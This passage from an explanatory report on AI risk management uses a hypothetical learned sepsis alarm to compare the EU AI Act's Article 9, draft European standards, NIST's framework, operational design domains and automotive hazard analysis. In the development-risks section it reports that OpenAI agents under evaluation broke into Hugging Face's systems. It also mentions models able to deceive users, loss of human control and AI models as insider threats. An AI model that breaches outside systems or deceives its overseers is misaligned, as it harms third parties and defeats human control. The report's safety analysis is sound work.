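| 9. Risk control | Order of preference, verification, residual risk | The maker adds a "not assessed" message and checks that it appears |
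| 10. Overall residual risk | Evaluation of all remaining risk together | The maker considers missed cases and false alarms together |
| 11. Review | Review of the risk management | A manager checks that the team followed its plan |
| 12. Pre-market and post-market activities | Collecting information, reviewing it, acting on it | The maker investigates a fall in detection at one hospital |

The draft places misuse under risk identification, which avoids the gap in Article 9's wording. Under its definition, foreseeable misuse can be intentional or unintentional, so the nurses' reliance on Alarm B's silence would count.

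The risk management file contains the records and documents that the process produces, including a written test plan. The post-market stage covers installation, use, maintenance, repair, modification and decommissioning. Alarm B's maker would therefore still have work to do when a hospital permanently switches the alarm off, such as checking that no ward still relies on it.

CEN-CENELEC's draft requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify acceptable levels. One maker could accept missing 20% of sepsis cases and another 10%, and the draft would not by itself rule out either. This flexibility is hard to avoid in a standard that covers everything from sepsis alarms to recruitment software. But a hospital would learn little about an alarm's safety from its conformity with the standard without also knowing the maker's criteria. The draft has a separate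 annex on fundamental rights, for which acceptability is harder to judge.

The draft closely resembles ISO 14971 because it has its roots in product safety, as noted in its introduction. Its definition of the risk management file comes from that standard, and its definition of risk management is adapted from ISO/IEC Guide 63, which covers safety in standards for medical devices. Alarm B's maker would find much of this familiar, but a company that sells software for ranking job applicants may never have kept a risk management file.

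ISO 14971 counts damage to property or the environment as harm in its own right, whereas according to the draft's introduction, such damage matters when it can affect people's health, safety or fundamental rights.

### Risk to people and risk to an organisation

CEN-CENELEC's draft is expressly "not intended for managing risk faced by organizations". ISO 31000, by contrast, is the general standard for risk management in organisations, and it defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. ISO/IEC 23894 applies that approach to AI. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an AI management system, which consists of the policies, roles and reviews an organisation uses to control its work with AI. Organisations can obtain certification to ISO/IEC 42001.

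The distinction affects what counts as a solution. Suppose a missed sepsis case could lead to a lawsuit against Alarm B's maker. The company could buy insurance, which ISO 31000 recognises as a legitimate way to treat a risk by sharing it. This would reduce the company's expected loss but leave the patient's probability of dying from sepsis unchanged, so it would contribute nothing towards Article 9.

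Reducing the risk to patients can also increase the risk to the company. If Alarm B's maker limited sales to wards where nurses also check every patient regularly, patients would be safer, but the company might earn less.

A process built around an organisation's objectives lets it weigh harm to patients against commercial gains, while Article 9 requires the residual risk to the people affected to be acceptable. An organisation can still make patient safety one of its objectives, and ISO/IEC 42001 also requires it to assess the effects of its AI systems on individuals and society. This difference may help explain why JTC 21 did not simply adopt the international texts. According to the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC, 2024), JTC 21 declined in 2024 to develop two key standards for the AI Act jointly with ISO and IEC. The draft does include an annex on ISO 31000.

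The first finished standard for the Act, EN 18286, falls between the two approaches. It covers the quality management system, the organisation-wide procedures that Article 17 requires of providers of high-risk AI. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July. Digital Policy Alert records that the EU cited the standard in its Official Journal on 14 October 2026. This citation made it a harmonised standard, so authorities presume that a provider who follows it meets the legal requirements it covers.

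An organisation that already uses ISO/IEC 42001 can reuse some of that work because EN 18286 maps the Act's obligations to the older standard, according to BSI's *BS EN 18286:2026*. However, an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not create the legal presumption. EN 18286 does, but only for quality management, so Alarm B's maker could have procedures that conform to EN 18286 and still have to show separately that its alarm meets Article 9.

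### The NIST framework

The United States has no federal equivalent of Article 9. The best-known American text is NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology released in January 2023 for voluntary use. It has four functions:

- **Govern:** the organisation sets policies, assigns responsibility and builds the habits that the other functions depend on. A hospital might name the person who can switch Alarm B off.
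- **Map:** it describes the system's purpose, its setting and the people it may affect. The hospital would note which wards treat patients on heart-slowing drugs.
- **Measure:** it tests and tracks the risks, with numbers where possible. The hospital would count missed cases on each ward.
- **Manage:** it decides which risks to treat first, provides the resources, and responds when something goes wrong. The hospital might restrict Alarm B to the wards where it works well.

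Map and Measure cover much the same work as risk analysis, evaluation and testing in the European draft, while Manage resembles risk control. Article 9 binds providers, but the NIST framework has a wider audience. A hospital, for example, can apply all four functions to a system it bought. The framework also covers risks to organisations as well as to individuals and society, so it does not separate a company's own risks from other people's the way the European draft does.

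No authority checks whether an organisation follows the framework, and NIST does not prescribe how much risk is tolerable. A company could therefore say it uses the framework after doing very little. But an organisation can also start with the parts it needs, without waiting for a law or a finished standard.

NIST is revising the framework. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed it to remove certain language, but the four functions remain, according to *NIST AI RMF 1.1* (2026), a guide for compliance staff. NIST also writes profiles, which adapt the framework to particular uses. *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) outlines one for critical infrastructure such as power systems. The profile is meant to cover deterministic behaviour, fail-safe operation and systems that "degrade gracefully". Examples include robots with redundant safety systems, and plant monitoring that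 checks for conditions in which engineers have not verified the AI. Much of this is familiar from conventional safety engineering. The redundant systems serve the same purpose as the independent interlocks that AECL left out of the Therac-25.

### The new dates and the dispute over delay

At the end of 2026, Article 9 is law but does not yet apply. The European Union adopted the amending regulation on 8 July 2026, and it entered into force on 27 July, days before the rules for many high-risk systems would have taken effect:

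| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Alarm B is in the second row. If it also had a use listed in Annex III, such as emergency triage, the maker would have to check whether the earlier date applied.

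The main argument for the delay is that the supporting standards are late. The Commission requested them in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and an extended one in August 2025. Many member states were also late in setting up the authorities and assessment procedures that the Act depends on. According to the regulation's preamble, keeping the original dates under these conditions would have raised costs unjustifiably.

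The missing harmonised standards are a reason for delay, but a limited one, because they made compliance more expensive and less certain, not impossible. In October 2026, European Parliament Research still counted EN 18286 as the only harmonised standard for the Act, with the rest in development. The risk management standard was still a draft, and it refers to another draft on logging, transparency and human oversight. But harmonised standards are voluntary, and a provider can show compliance with Article 9 without one. Medical device manufacturers have long used ISO 14971 to do similar work.

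The delay has critics on both sides. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding, and that the amendments are largely cosmetic and only bought time. This criticism of the amendments is partly right for Article 9, whose wording did not change, but the Commission's new duty to set aside overlapping requirements could still make a real difference to companies like Alarm B's maker. Civil society groups instead want EU leaders to back full enforcement of the Act, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

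The delay to Article 9 removes more protection where no other law requires risk management. Alarm B's maker must manage risks to sepsis patients under medical device law regardless of Article 9. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants must comply with data protection and discrimination law, but has no comparable duty to run a product risk management process before December 2027.

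The new dates are also fixed, so they will not move automatically if the standards are late again. *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional measure to speed up the work, which lets the two bodies skip the final vote if the enquiry is positive. Comments from the enquiry then go into the next version. If CEN and CENELEC use this route for the risk management draft, providers could get the standard sooner, but with problems that reviewers had already pointed out.

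Speed also makes it more important to know who is writing the standards. Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called on the Commission to have the standards bodies work more openly (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). According to the European Ombudsman, a complainant had earlier asked the Commission for the affiliations of JTC 21's experts and the minutes of its Working Group 2. The project page of DIN, the German standards body, lists that group as responsible for the risk management draft. The request is reasonable because many providers will probably treat the finished standard as the practical meaning of Article 9.

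Even after the new dates, some systems will remain exempt. If Alarm B's maker lawfully sells a first copy in July 2028, it can keep selling the same type and model after 2 August without meeting Article 9, as long as the design does not change significantly. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030. The exemption saves companies from redoing finished work, but it suits a learned system poorly. If Alarm B's performance declined because patients or treatments had changed, its maker might need to retrain it. If the retraining counted as a significant design change, the exemption would end, so the maker would have a financial reason to leave the old model in place.

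## Deciding which uses, conditions and harms to cover

Before anyone looks for hazards, the maker has to decide which uses of the system, operating conditions and kinds of harm to cover. Mistakes at this stage are hard to correct later. If the maker of a sepsis alarm never considers children, its analysts are unlikely to ask how well the alarm works for them.

For conventional software, analysts usually start from a system boundary, a specification and a list of losses to prevent. Alarm A's written rule further limits what they need to consider. For example, a patient's ethnicity can affect the alarm only through the two readings it uses or the way staff take them. Alarm B may have learned any pattern in its training records, so its maker also has to ask where the records came from and which patients are missing from them.

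| | Starting point for Alarm A | What Alarm B's maker adds |
|---|---|---|
| Uses | Alerting nurses, as the specification describes | Uses that the maker did not intend but can expect |
| Conditions | Laboratory results arrive on time and in the right units | Patients and treatments resemble those in the training records |
| Harms | Death or injury from untreated sepsis | Worse performance for some groups, and other interference with fundamental rights |

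The columns overlap in practice. ISO 14971 requires manufacturers to consider foreseeable misuse of any medical device, and Alarm A could also work poorly for some groups.

### Operational design domains

Engineers who work on automated cars call the conditions in which a system should work its operational design domain. *J3016* (2021), a standard on driving automation from the engineering society SAE International, includes weather, geography, time of day, and road and traffic features in its definition. One of its examples is a driverless truck that carries parts from a seaport to a distribution centre 30 miles away, only in daylight and on specified roads.

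The developer sets the domain, and the car should be able to detect whether it is inside it. In *A Framework for Automated Driving System Testable Cases and Scenarios*, a report for the US road safety agency, Thorn, Kimmel and Chaka (2018) sorted the possible conditions into six categories: physical infrastructure, operational constraints such as speed limits, objects, connectivity, environmental conditions and zones. They found that many conditions have no clear boundary. Rain ranges from drizzle to downpour, so a developer who permits "light rain" still has to decide where light rain ends.

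Some conditions also change during a journey. In another SAE example, a car needs visible lane markings but can manage for a short stretch without them. If they stay hidden longer, it prompts the driver to take over. Alarm B's maker would similarly have to decide whether the alarm can keep working when laboratory results arrive ten minutes late, and when the laboratory closes for the weekend.

Khlaaf proposed in 2023 that developers of other AI systems should also define such domains. Roads and weather mean little for most of these systems, so she replaced the driving categories with five of her own:

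- **Application:** the field of use, such as health or finance.
- **Users and agents:** everyone involved, including the people whose data trained the system and the people it judges.
- **Vector:** the part or interface through which harm can arise, such as the training data or the screen.
- **Protected characteristics:** age, sex, race, disability and others.
- **Assets:** what the organisation needs to protect, such as data and equipment.

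Analysts record each hazard in a worksheet row with a field for each category, and they have to consider every category, even those that seem unlikely to be a source of risk. One of Khlaaf's sample rows concerns a skin cancer classifier whose training images do not properly represent some groups. The row links the health application, the training data and race to a higher risk that the classifier will miss cancer in people who are not white. An analyst who considered only the classifier's average accuracy could easily overlook this risk.

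Khlaaf argues that assessing the risk of a general model without a stated domain is intractable, because the model has too many applications and each brings its own risks. Her lists contain 17 applications, 8 main kinds of user or agent and 19 protected characteristics, which makes 2,584 combinations before an analyst considers vectors or assets. Limiting the application to health leaves 152. She compares this with aviation, where regulators certify a particular aircraft design against specified requirements and have no procedure for certifying a "generic" vehicle.

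The argument is convincing for harms that depend on the setting, as nearly all of Alarm B's do. A missed case is more dangerous on a ward without frequent checks, and testing the model alone cannot show which kind of ward will use it. The argument is weaker for harms that depend mostly on what a system can do, such as helping someone build a weapon, because a person with that aim will ignore the stated domain.

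### A domain statement for Alarm B

A short statement for Alarm B might read as follows:

- **Purpose:** to prompt a nurse to examine a patient for possible sepsis. The alarm does not diagnose sepsis or rule it out.
- **Patients:** people aged 18 or over on general medical and surgical wards.
- **Data:** heart rate and temperature from the past four hours, and laboratory results in the stated units.
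- **Staff:** nurses who have had training on the alarm and who also check every patient on regular rounds.
- **Exclusions:** children's, maternity and intensive care wards, and any new type of ward until the maker has tested the alarm on its patients.
- **Outside the domain:** the alarm shows "not assessed" and notifies the nurse.

The alarm can enforce part of this automatically by checking a patient's age and ward and detecting a missing temperature. The hospital has to check whether nurses still make their rounds, because the alarm can't detect that.

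The statement does not mention drugs that slow the heart, because the maker doesn't know that they matter. A list of exclusions covers only the problems somebody has thought of. California's draft rules for automated cars, which Thorn and colleagues describe, asked developers for both the domain and the common conditions, such as snow and fog, that their cars could not handle. Alarm B's statement also combines permitted wards with exclusions. Its rule about new types of ward would keep the alarm out of the new cardiac ward until someone had tested it there, even though nobody suspected the drug. But patients on general wards take the same drug, and the statement does not protect them.

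Narrowing the domain would reduce the number of errors inside it, but patients outside it also get sepsis, and without an alarm they depend entirely on the nurses. A maker could also define the domain so narrowly that almost every failure counted as the hospital's fault. The legal duty to consider foreseeable misuse limits this tactic, because the maker has to think about uses it has excluded.

### Doing what was intended and being safe

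A domain statement describes where a system should work, but a system can work as intended and still cause harm. Khlaaf criticises AI developers for confusing working as intended with being safe. Many use "safety" to mean alignment, the effort to make a system's goals and behaviour match human values and intentions. She classifies alignment as a system requirement rather than a safety requirement, because it describes what people want from the system.

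She illustrates this with an automated car. One requirement is that the car move into the correct lane for a turn. The matching safety requirement is that it not cross a lane boundary if this would force another driver, travelling at a legal speed, to brake, accelerate or swerve at more than 2 metres per second squared. A car that always reached the right lane by cutting in front of others would meet the first requirement but not the second.

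Alarm B could fail in a similar way. It might achieve exactly the detection and false-alarm rates that its specification sets. But if the 200 patients it misses are the ones on the heart-slowing drug, the alarm gives them no protection, and a team that checked only whether it did what its designers intended would find nothing wrong.

The list of harms therefore can't come from the specification alone. Khlaaf adapts the severity categories of MIL-STD-882E to include incitement, manipulation, radicalisation and discrimination that may lead to mental or physical harm. The list should also include risks to fundamental rights. If Alarm B detected 85% of cases in one ethnic group and 60% in another, that difference would belong on the list even if the overall detection rate met the target.

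Khlaaf also argues that alignment should not count as a subset of safety. That is reasonable as a warning against treating alignment as sufficient, but analysts should still cover misalignment as one possible cause of harm among others. A system that pursues something its developers did not intend can hurt people, and Khlaaf's own account of safety includes failures that occur while a system is trying to meet its purpose.

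### When misuse is reasonably foreseeable

What counts as misuse depends on the intended purpose, which a provider can widen by accident. CEN-CENELEC's draft standard uses the AI Act's definition of intended purpose, which covers the context and conditions of use that the provider specifies in its instructions, technical documentation and sales material. If the instructions limit Alarm B to adults but the provider promises "protection on every ward" in a brochure, use on a children's ward may be part of the intended purpose.

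**Nurses treat silence as proof of health.** Whether this is misuse depends on what the provider's materials say. If the brochure promises that nurses can concentrate on the patients the alarm picks out, relying on silence is close to what the provider intended. If the instructions tell nurses to keep checking everyone, it is misuse, and the numbers make it easy to foresee. Alarm B stays silent for 17,300 patients a year, of whom 200 (about 1.2%) have sepsis, compared with 5% of all patients. A nurse who trusts the silence will be right almost 99 times out of 100, and will probably trust it more each month.

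SAE International counts over-reliance due to complacency as misuse or abuse of driving automation. It also distinguishes monitoring from receptivity, which is a person's ability to respond to a signal. Someone can respond to a fire alarm without watching it, but a driver using adaptive cruise control has to watch the road rather than wait for a warning. Alarm B's instructions should state whether nurses need to monitor patients themselves or only respond to the alarm, because a nurse who only waits for the alarm has no way of finding the 200 patients it misses.

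**A children's ward adopts the alarm.** Article 9, as reproduced on European Commission guidance pages, requires providers to consider a system's effects on people under 18 "in view of its intended purpose". A provider that specified adults only could argue that this duty does not cover the children's ward. The duty to consider foreseeable misuse probably does, because the ward has the same need, may use the same records system, and might be able to switch the alarm on with one setting. If the alarm blocked assessments of anyone under 18, staff would have to enter false birth dates to get around it, which is much harder to foresee. A 17-year-old on an adult ward is a more ordinary case, because the alarm may assess that patient without anyone deciding to misuse it.

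**Another program uses the scores.** The definition of misuse includes interaction with other AI systems. A hospital's bed-planning program might read Alarm B's scores and recommend early discharge for patients with low ones. Here too, a low score is treated as evidence of health, although no nurse has misunderstood it. Alarm B's maker should expect this kind of use if it offers a data connection for other software. It is less clear whether the maker should expect an insurer to obtain the scores and use them to set premiums. The maker can imagine this, but much depends on whether the product makes it easy to export scores.

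The law sets no probability above which misuse becomes reasonably foreseeable. Article 9 also doesn't specify how much research a provider must do into its customers' habits, or when a warning in the manual is enough. It refers to the deployer's expected training and the presumable context of use. The draft standard adds that foreseeable behaviour includes the behaviour of all types of relevant users, so Alarm B's maker can't plan only for a rested, well-trained nurse on a quiet shift.

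The provider has to make these judgements and be ready to defend them. It would be sensible to record the reasons for leaving a case out, because those reasons may later stop being valid. For example, once one hospital has reported that its children's ward uses the alarm, the provider would find it hard to argue that the next such case was unforeseeable.

### Models with no single use

A domain statement is hard to write for a general-purpose model, such as one that powers a chatbot, because the same model may draft letters, write software and answer medical questions. The nearest parallel in driving is a car that can drive itself anywhere, whose domain the ISO standard *Road Vehicles* describes as unlimited.

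The EU regulates these models separately from AI systems such as Alarm B. The most advanced models have extra duties because they may pose "systemic risk", which the Act ties to high-impact capabilities and to harm that can spread widely. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers can choose to show that they meet these duties by following the safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The duties are binding, and the EU has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests to developers on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

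The Code starts with risks and capabilities instead of a use. A developer first compiles a list of risks that the model could pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also include four specified risks, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the text, sets out:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents;
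- loss of human control over a model;
- help with large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make important decisions.

The developer then looks for what could cause each risk. The Code separates capabilities (what a model can do) from propensities (what it tends to do). For example, a model may be able to deceive its users but rarely do so. The developer also considers the model's circumstances, including what tools it can access, how many users it has and how closely humans oversee it.

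Next, the developer writes scenarios for how the harm could happen. For example, a criminal with little expertise might use the model to attack a hospital's computers. The developer tests how much the model would help and estimates the probability and severity of the harm. To judge the result, it defines tiers of risk by measurable capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. In this scenario, a model might reach a tier when it can find and exploit a serious flaw without expert help. The Code also requires a safety margin, because tests may underestimate a model's capabilities and safeguards may fail.

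Many developers already had their own frameworks for testing for dangerous capabilities and responding to them. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) compares the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI with the Code's requirements for identifying risks. In July 2026, OpenAI published its own account of how its safety work matches the Code, according to Daws's *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (2026). These frameworks let a developer assess a model before anyone knows all its uses, but companies write them and can revise them on their own.

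Khlaaf argues that a general model needs a separate risk assessment for each intended use, and that capability tests do not provide one. Tests for cyberattacks and weapons cover some rare disasters, but a model could pass them all and still leave a drug allergy out of a patient's summary, a mistake that could happen on any hospital ward.

Defenders of the Code can reply that it does cover use. It requires developers to test a model with the kinds of tools and surrounding software they expect it to have in practice, and to explain their assumptions about how people will use it and build it into other systems. It also lists inappropriate use among the sources of risk. Under the law, a company that builds a sepsis alarm on a general model becomes the provider of that alarm and must carry out the risk management that Article 9 requires for that particular use. Somebody also has to examine the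 model's capabilities, because attackers will not keep to any list of intended uses.

The reply works well for dangerous capabilities and for products with a clear provider, but less well for ordinary errors in uses that nobody planned. The Code's tests assess systemic risks, and one omitted allergy would not normally count as a systemic risk. Suppose a nurse types a patient's readings into a general chatbot and asks whether they suggest sepsis. The chatbot's maker has not sold it as a medical product, and the hospital has not bought a sepsis alarm, so it is quite possible that nobody has assessed this use. Official scrutiny of developers' assumptions may also be limited. The EU unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

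### Risks during development

Harm can also occur before a product has any customers. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models, as Stan reported. Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions on computers. An analysis that covered only customers' use of a finished product would have left out this harm to an outside company.

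Article 9 deals with this kind of event only awkwardly, because its first two steps cover risks that arise when people use the system. The Code is broader and also covers development before release, allowing a developer to continue developing a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. The developer's own use of a model counts as use, including the use of one model to build or evaluate another. The European Commission's text lists AI models among the possible insider threats to a developer's security, alongside disgruntled employees.

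Conventional engineers know that tests can be dangerous, and the formal acceptance of risk in MIL-STD-882E covers tests as well as normal service. But a copy of Alarm A on an engineer's computer can't reach a patient unless someone connects it to a ward, whereas an agent that can write and run its own commands may find a connection that its developers overlooked. The system boundary for such an agent should include the test environment and the networks it can reach, and analysts need to look for hazards there before the first test.

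Developing Alarm B also carries risks, though less dramatic ones. Its maker holds the records of thousands of patients, who could suffer if the records leaked. Labelling training data can also harm the people who do it. One of Khlaaf's sample hazards is a worker having to read hateful material directed at their own gender identity. Labelling sepsis records is unlikely to be that distressing. A ward trial needs more care. If nurses see Alarm B's output before the maker knows how many cases it misses, they may begin to assume that a patient doesn't have sepsis when no alarm sounds. Hiding the output until the results are in avoids that risk.

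## Identifying hazards in a learned system

Once Alarm B's maker has decided which uses, conditions and harms to cover, it can start looking for hazards. It has to look beyond malfunctions. When the alarm misses a sepsis patient who takes a heart-slowing drug, every component is working and the program has no bug. Carmakers had the same difficulty with cameras and driver assistance, and they now have separate standards for harm that follows a malfunction and harm that occurs without one.

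### Harm without a malfunction

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, deals with malfunctions. Engineers rate each hazardous event by its severity, exposure (how often the driving situation arises) and controllability (how well the people involved can avoid the harm). A lookup table converts the three ratings into an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D, or "QM", which means ordinary quality management is enough. The analysis assumes that the car is safe as long as it works as its designers intended.

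A car that brakes automatically for pedestrians can be dangerous even when no part has failed. For example, low sun can hide a pedestrian from a working camera. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448, 2022) supplements ISO 26262 for such cases. It covers functional insufficiencies, which are gaps in the specification or limits to the system's performance. A triggering condition is a circumstance, such as low sun, that turns an insufficiency into dangerous behaviour. For Alarm B, the insufficiency is that the model relies on a fast heartbeat to detect sepsis, and the triggering condition is that a sepsis patient takes the drug that slows the heart.

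ISO (2022) accepts that these insufficiencies could count as systematic faults under the definitions in IEC 61508. They have a separate standard for a practical reason: a code review can find a programming error, but engineers have to drive or simulate many situations to find that a camera performs poorly in low sun. A low rating under ISO 26262 does not rule out these insufficiencies either. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) describes a perception module with a QM rating that may still fail to identify objects on the road, although no hardware has failed.

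ISO 21448 sorts scenarios into four areas, shown here with examples for Alarm B:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1: a feverish adult with a fast heartbeat, whose laboratory results arrive on time | Area 2: the laboratory closes for the weekend |
| **Unknown** | Area 4: a patient takes a new drug that turns out not to affect the alarm | Area 3: a sepsis patient takes the heart-slowing drug |

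The aim is to shrink areas 2 and 3. If a doctor tells the maker that some drugs slow the heart, the scenario moves from area 3 to area 2. If the maker then adds patients' medication to the model's inputs, retrains the model and confirms that it detects these cases, the scenario moves to area 1. Developers must also show that the remaining risk from area 3 meets their acceptance criteria, according to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025). This is difficult because nobody can list the scenarios in area 3.

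Developers therefore search for unknown scenarios as well as reasoning about known ones. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) describes the usual route from the operational design domain to triggering conditions, then to scenarios and concrete tests. Some of this can be automated. In *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026), a program builds simulated layouts with blocked views, clutter or narrow passages and runs navigation software through them. If the software breaks a safety limit, the program flags the layout as an area 3 scenario. This search can find combinations that no engineer imagined, but only of the kinds of obstacle already included in the simulator.

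ISO 21448 applies mainly to systems that have to perceive their surroundings. *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) extends both earlier standards to AI in vehicles, including uses that ISO 21448 leaves out, such as an engine controller that optimises its own performance. It leaves hazard analysis of the whole vehicle to the earlier standards. Its additions include a model of how errors arise in AI systems, a safety analysis of the AI system that draws on test results, and a safety analysis of the datasets.

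The dataset analysis departs most from conventional practice, because it treats data as something engineers specify, design and check. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) suggests applying HAZOP guide words to a dataset. A team applying "no" might notice that it has no pictures of pedestrians at night. For Alarm B, a team applying "less" might ask which patients are rarer in the training records than on the wards.

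*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) points out that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes someone has already translated the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component. There is no settled way to do this for cars that drive themselves but may ask the driver to take over. ISO lists the specification as due for revision.

### Where to look

The vehicle standards supply a vocabulary, but an analyst also needs a list of places to search. These eight sources of hazard matter for most learned systems:

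| Source | Possible hazard in Alarm B | How to look for it |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | Records date sepsis from the diagnosis, hours after it began, so the alarm learns to sound late | Have doctors reread a sample of records |
| Unrepresentative data | Few patients in the training records took the heart-slowing drug | Compare the records with the hospital's own patients |
| Proxy target | The maker counts "received antibiotics" as sepsis, so the alarm predicts doctors' decisions | List patients for whom the two differ |
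| Changed inputs | A ward starts taking temperatures every eight hours instead of every four | Ask each ward and laboratory what could change |
| Feedback | Early treatment prevents full sepsis, and the retraining data counts these patients as false alarms | Follow a patient's record after the alarm sounds |
| Over-reliance | Nurses skip their rounds when the alarm is silent | Watch nurses during a trial |
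| Attack | Someone alters readings before they reach the alarm | Trace every connection that brings in data |
| Other systems | A program moves low-scoring patients to a ward that takes fewer readings, so the alarm has less data on them | List every program that uses the scores |

Several of these hazards are hard to see in a test score. Many researchers compute their sepsis labels from vital signs and laboratory results, then train a model on the same measurements. *Early Prediction of Sepsis in the ICU Using Machine Learning*, a review, warns that the model may then only repeat the definition of sepsis, without detecting anything earlier. Schamoni and colleagues avoided this by having clinical experts label the cases, but the experts gave only one label a day, while computed labels are usually hourly.

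Labels can also be proxies. According to *Progress in sepsis prediction models*, researchers often define sepsis by a combination of blood cultures, antibiotics and changes in an organ-failure score. Doctors order the first two, so a patient whose sepsis nobody recognised may be labelled "no sepsis". A correct alarm for that patient would then count as a false positive.

Including treatments among the inputs causes a related problem, which a developer can check for by retraining the model without them. In *Early prediction of sepsis in the ICU*, leaving out data on ventilators and drugs that raise blood pressure lowered the model's score from 0.881 to 0.858, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing, so the model did not depend heavily on them. The study also excluded patients who died in their first 24 hours in intensive care, who may include the fastest-moving cases. The researchers got similar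 results with a looser rule, a stay of at least 24 hours, but that rule excludes the same early deaths, so the check does not show whether the model would work for those patients.

Even an apparently objective reading may be less accurate for some people. *Diagnostic suspicion bias and machine learning* cites racial biases in temperature and blood oxygen measurements. The study's sepsis model made no more errors for non-white or Hispanic patients, though the paper warns that its patient selection could have introduced bias before any data reached the model.

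Changes in working practices deserve as much attention as changes in the patient population. *Validation is not enough* examined clinical AI systems in use, including a sepsis model that had assessed 26,000 patients. In one recurring failure, performance declined after working practices changed, even though the patient population had not changed much.

A hazard analysis can easily leave out attacks, because ISO 21448 assigns them to a separate standard. In *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices*, Mitra, Hallajiyan and colleagues (2025) examined 15 medical devices on the American market that use machine learning. They judged 11 vulnerable to false data, although they had to guess what kind of model several of the devices used. An attacker could supply false data through a weakness in a connected camera or glucose meter, without breaking into the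 device itself.

### The dispute over FMEA

Engineers disagree about which of the conventional methods suit this search, and most of the argument concerns failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA). Khlaaf argues against using it on AI models, in five steps:

1. FMEA comes from hardware safety, where engineers know what each part should do and can measure how often it fails.
2. Software failures are systematic, so software has no failure rate of this kind.
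3. Methods built around random failures therefore do little to uncover the design flaws behind systematic ones.
4. FMEA examines components, but some harms emerge only from the behaviour of the whole system.
5. Machine learning models are large, complex and hard to predict, which makes all of this worse.

She concludes that FMEA cannot uncover the new kinds of harm that AI may cause. She would start from a framework for whole systems, such as MIL-STD-882E, and keep FMEA for hardware components within it.

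The point about components is the most convincing. If Alarm B's worksheet has one row for the model and lists its failure as "wrong output", the team learns almost nothing from it. The point about failure rates is weaker, because an analyst can trace a systematic failure to its effects without knowing its rate. Entering a failure frequency for the model would be a mistake, though, because a model doesn't wear out as a pump does.

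People who use FMEA for machine learning mostly change what counts as a component. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) proposes a version called AI-FMEA, which covers data, models, tools, attacks, governance and the people around the system. Analysts record the causes of each failure, the signals that would reveal it and the controls against it. Part of such a worksheet for Alarm B might read:

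| Component | Failure | Effect | Signal | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data selection | Too few patients on the drug | The alarm misses their sepsis | The drug is rarer in the records than on the wards | Collect more records |
| Laboratory link | The format of results changes | The alarm reads no lactate value | A sudden rise in missing values | Show "not assessed" |
| Alert delivery | The message goes to a nurse who is off duty | Nobody examines the patient | Unanswered alarms | Pass the alarm to a second nurse |

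This version partly addresses Khlaaf's objection because it includes human failings such as excessive trust in automation. It still identifies single failures better than combinations of failures.

Practitioners seem open to using FMEA and STPA to assess social and ethical risks. Rismani and Shelby (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, interviewed 30 people in the industry about this use. Their findings suggest that both methods can structure the work suitably but are difficult to fit into the industry's fast pace. A follow-up study, *Beyond the ML Model* (2023), applied both methods to the development of a text-to-image model.

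The two sides differ more in tone than in substance. Khlaaf objects to using FMEA to establish that a model is safe, while AI-FMEA mostly checks the process around the model. Alarm B's maker could reasonably use AI-FMEA to check that process, alongside a method that starts from the whole ward.

### A mammography robot and a delivery drone

In a 2026 case study of the MammoBot breast-screening robot, Stefanakos and colleagues worked with radiographers, engineers and patient representatives to diagram the procedure in eight stages. They applied the five guide words of SHARD, the software version of HAZOP, to the actions and decisions in the diagram. Then they used STPA to look for unsafe actions by the radiographer or the patient.

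SHARD mostly revealed timing problems and wrong values. The robot might start moving before anyone had confirmed the patient's posture, or use a badly calibrated limit. Technical faults dominated the early stages, such as system startup, while later stages had more sequencing errors. STPA showed that a radiographer might take an X-ray before checking that the patient was steady, and that a patient might move too soon or fail to mention discomfort. It also identified seven errors that could occur at any stage, including too much trust in the automation.

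The team revised all 19 of its original requirements and added eight new ones. It credits 13 of these 27 changes to SHARD alone, seven to STPA alone and seven to both. One new requirement keeps the X-ray locked until the patient is stable and has agreed, the arms are still, and the radiographer has confirmed.

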